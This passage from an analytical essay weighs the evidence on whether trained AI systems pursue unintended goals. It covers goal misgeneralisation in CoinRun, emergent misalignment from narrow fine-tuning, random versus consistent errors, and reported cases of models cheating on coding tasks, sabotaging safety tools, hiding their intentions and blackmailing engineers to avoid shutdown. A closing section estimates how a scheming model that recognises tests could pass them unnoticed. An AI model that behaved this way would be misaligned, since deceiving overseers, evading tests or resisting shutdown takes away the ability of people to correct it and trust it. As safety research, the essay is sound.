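Suppose a system can solve 80% of its tasks. On the rest, it can either admit failure or hand in something that looks right, which fools the grader half the time. Its average score is 80% if it admits failure and 90% if it bluffs. Training that strengthens whatever scores higher will strengthen bluffing, even if honesty and bluffing are the only possibilities. The problem here is that training selects for the wrong target, whereas in step 4 nothing selects for success.

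Christiano therefore has to defend a different premise from people who argue from the number of goals. They need to show that training leaves most of the weight on bad goals, either because it can't distinguish them from good ones or because the intended goal takes too many bits to specify. He needs to show that graders reward what merely looks good, and to give some reason to think that this leads systems to seek power.

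Refuting the counting argument doesn't bring the chance of scheming down to 0.1%, so Belrose and Pope must establish a premise of their own, that whatever makes networks generalise on ordinary tasks also favours honest systems over schemers that would pass the same tests. They briefly give two reasons. One is that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve. The other is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape.

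These are the right kind of reasons, since they concern how networks learn. The first is much weaker now that leading systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The second may still carry some weight, but a system could also learn to treat that subtle sign as a large difference, just as a chess program must learn that moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

Christiano's first premise is easier to test, because engineers can check how often their graders reward bad work that looks good. Finding such errors would fall far short of showing that a system would attempt a takeover, though a system that had come to care only about its score would have a reason to take over the grading.

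## What trained AI systems have been found to do

A trained system might do what its designers intended, do something similar but wrong, or do something arbitrary. If training were like drawing a goal at random from all possible goals, nearly every result would be arbitrary. Researchers can check this by changing a trained system's situation and watching what it does.

### The agent that ran to the right

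The agent that Davis cited for running past a coin played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

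This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. "Get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward in training, so more levels of the same kind couldn't have separated them. The formula for finite lists of hypotheses doesn't help here, because it applies only when later cases come from the same source as the training examples.

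An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score is hardly any evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

The change Davis mentioned was to place the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agents much more likely to go for it. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the number used in *CoinRun*, that would be 2,000 levels where running right could miss the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to fetch coins throughout the level, although a rule of fetching them only near the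 right-hand end would have fitted the training equally well.

Other learned behaviours were harder to change. In one maze game, an agent played a mouse looking for cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training gave no indication of whether colour or shape mattered.

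These wrong goals were not arbitrary, since each had coincided with reward in training and the behaviour was consistent when the researchers repeated the training from different random starts. The researchers suggest that agents often pick up such stand-ins because they are easier to learn than the intended goal. If so, what an agent learns depends on the training levels and on which goals its network learns most easily.

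The CoinRun experiment also supports Belrose and Pope's doubt that we can always find a "goal slot", a single component that holds a system's goal. The part of the agents that chose moves learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward learned to associate reward with a location.

CoinRun shows that a system can be capable and still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, but it can't show how often this would happen in more capable systems. The agents had never read anything about coins, whereas a language model knows what a coin is before anyone rewards it for fetching one. The agents also had no way to hide their error, so moving the coin was enough to expose it. A scheming system that recognised the new levels as a test could fetch the coin to hide its real goal.

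### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this produced a model that praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

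This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't produce it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Training on correct advice had no such effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

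The rule "give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else" would also have fitted that training. There are nine areas, counting the eight subjects and code. A model that has learned to be bad in one area could be good or bad in each of the other eight, which makes 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Only one pattern is bad in every area, so if all were equally likely, it would have a probability of about 0.4%. Training nevertheless pushed the models towards general misbehaviour, though more on some questions than others.

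Researchers later investigated why. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by efficiency (how small a change to the network is needed to fit the examples) and stability (how well the solution survives small disturbances). Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but left the model noticeably better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong case. They tested only one model and one kind of advice, so a narrow solution may exist that their schedules didn't reach.

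Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models using only a score that favoured inaccurate answers. The models had no bad answers to copy, but they still became broadly misaligned. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. If a network already has a concept of badness, "be bad" takes fewer bits to specify than "be bad about cars but nothing else".

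Nadaf looked for that concept in a model with 14 billion parameters before any bad training. He found a few directions in its internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, even when both say the same words. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. When he added the directions to the model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. However, the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the experiment doesn't show how a model could learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment. When Nadaf trained this model on insecure code, it behaved no worse than when he presented the code as educational, so the difference Betley found between the two may not hold for every model.

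Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model fine-tuned on bad examples takes on an evil character. They measured how far 822 test questions were from the bad examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness across 12 combinations of model and data. When they only told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, although the content stayed the same.

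*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives more weight to character. It reports that bringing the training context closer to a model's default persona made the trained behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. The mechanism is still disputed, but on either account the spread depends on what the model was like before the training, and researchers can partly predict it.

The damage was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of good health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakens a feature linked to the model's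 usual role as an assistant. Strengthening that feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model studied.

This evidence is partly encouraging for more capable systems, because if a network has a concept of good behaviour, a modest amount of training may be enough to select it. But a small flaw in the training may select something bad just as easily. The bad behaviour in these experiments was also easy to catch, because the models did little to hide it and made suggestions such as robbing a bank.

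### Consistent and random errors

In CoinRun and emergent misalignment, systems erred in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of AI error is consistent in this way and how much is random. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into statistical bias, the consistent part, and variance, the random part.

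Suppose a model writes code that passes a certain test with probability *q*, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − *q*, and it divides as follows:

$$1-q = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{consistent}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{random}}.$$

The table applies this to three models that each attempt two tests ten times.

| Results | Error | Consistent part | Random part | Random share |
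| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always passes one test, always fails the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test five times | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test nine times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two models fail equally often, but only the first fails predictably. The third shows that the random share is easy to misread. On a single test, the share equals *q*, so rarer failures look more random. A model whose errors are 90% random may be very good, and the share doesn't measure how harmful its failures are.

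Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of a model's error rose with the length of its reasoning and the number of actions it took on coding tasks. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were considerably more random but about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly less random, so length itself may not be the cause. Perhaps reasoning that has already become incoherent tends to run longer.

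Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be more random on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and Llama 3 models didn't show it on one of the two sets of questions.

Random errors are easier to fix than consistent ones, because a developer can combine several attempts. In an experiment with the model o4-mini, averaging answers reduced the random part of the error in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the consistent part unchanged. Averaging nine answers, for example, would reduce a random part of 0.09 to 0.01. This works for exam questions, but not for irreversible actions, where a developer can't collect several attempts first.

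Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a wrong goal. One of their reasons is a counting argument. They write that systems that optimise one fixed objective have measure zero among all the ways a system could behave over time, so we shouldn't expect such behaviour "without considerable effort". But programs that add correctly are also extremely rare among possible programs, and training produces them. Counting possible goals leads to an expectation of competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and counting possible behaviours to an expectation of no steady goal at all, but we can't predict from either count what the considerable effort that goes into training will produce.

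Hägele and colleagues' measurements are better evidence than the count, but the models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, are well behind today's best, and most of the tasks had clear right answers. They worry that when the training objective itself is wrong, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Christiano describes such a case when he warns about systems that learn to game their grading.

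### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 tasks, each in four versions. Its main score is the probability that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this score.

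Some drop is inevitable, since small risks add up over 16 tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If every try had the same independent chance of success, it would get all 16 right for 70% of the families. It actually did so for 92.4%, which means its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

The published scores also show how often four tries at the same question are all wrong and how often they are mixed.

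| Model | Right on one try | Four tries all wrong | Four tries mixed | All 16 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 94.9% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, highest effort | 97.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high effort | 68.7% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

Extra reasoning removed nearly all of Astra's inconsistency but none of its consistent failure. Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, still had more mixed results than consistent failures, so this pattern doesn't hold for all good models. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half the lost reliability to each kind of failure, averaged over all 18 models.

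About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three accounted for 11 in total. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what was different, much as an agent might keep running right after the coin has moved.

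These scores don't measure everyday reliability, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People made mistakes too. The researchers dropped any family of questions if fewer than three of four people solved its original question, but individuals working without tools still got only 91% of the remaining original questions right.

Scores are rising quickly with newer models. GPT-6 Astra got all 16 right for 83.4% of families, and its successor did so for 92.4%. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. This supports the view that developers can correct such failures. But the exam measures mistakes that a model has no evident reason to make, so we can't infer from it whether a more capable model would behave well if it had a reason not to.

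### Correctable failures and hidden ones

On the optimistic reading, training goes wrong in recognisable ways, and developers can find each fault and train it away. Anthropic recently had AI agents work as researchers on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The best method improved safety while preserving the capabilities tested, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the tests were only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

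On a pessimistic reading, developers remove only the faults their tests reveal. Wang and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but in other tests it deceived users and undermined oversight more often than before. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it. Nadaf likewise found that editing a model's weights after bad training left the underlying disposition in place.

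Training can also produce concealment that nobody asked for. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental Anthropic model trained in real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes this as cheating on coding tasks that spread to wider misbehaviour. It is a strong example of harmful generalisation and much closer to scheming than CoinRun is, though the researchers did catch it.

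Released models have also misbehaved. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic (2026) describes a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him after he rejected its code. In the same work, Anthropic searched for misconduct in simulations with models from six developers. Such searches show that misconduct is possible but don't measure how common it is.

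How much a clean record should reassure us depends on how well a schemer could recognise tests. A schemer that recognised 99% of tests and misbehaved in the rest would have about a one in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 independent tests, so a perfect record would be strong evidence against such a schemer. If it recognised 99.99%, it would pass them all about 90% of the time, and a perfect record would be almost no evidence against it. A cautious schemer could also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, so that it missed some opportunities to misbehave but was never exposed.

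Even the best models still get some easy questions wrong, which makes a flawless schemer somewhat less plausible. But most of those errors involve images, and a schemer could probably hide its aims without being able to count objects in an image. On the exam's families of mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 98.3% of the time.

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data and found that a feature they call the "toxic persona" became more active with as little as 5% bad data, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. But they had identified the feature by studying models that misbehaved openly, and a model scheming toward an unfamiliar goal might not activate it.
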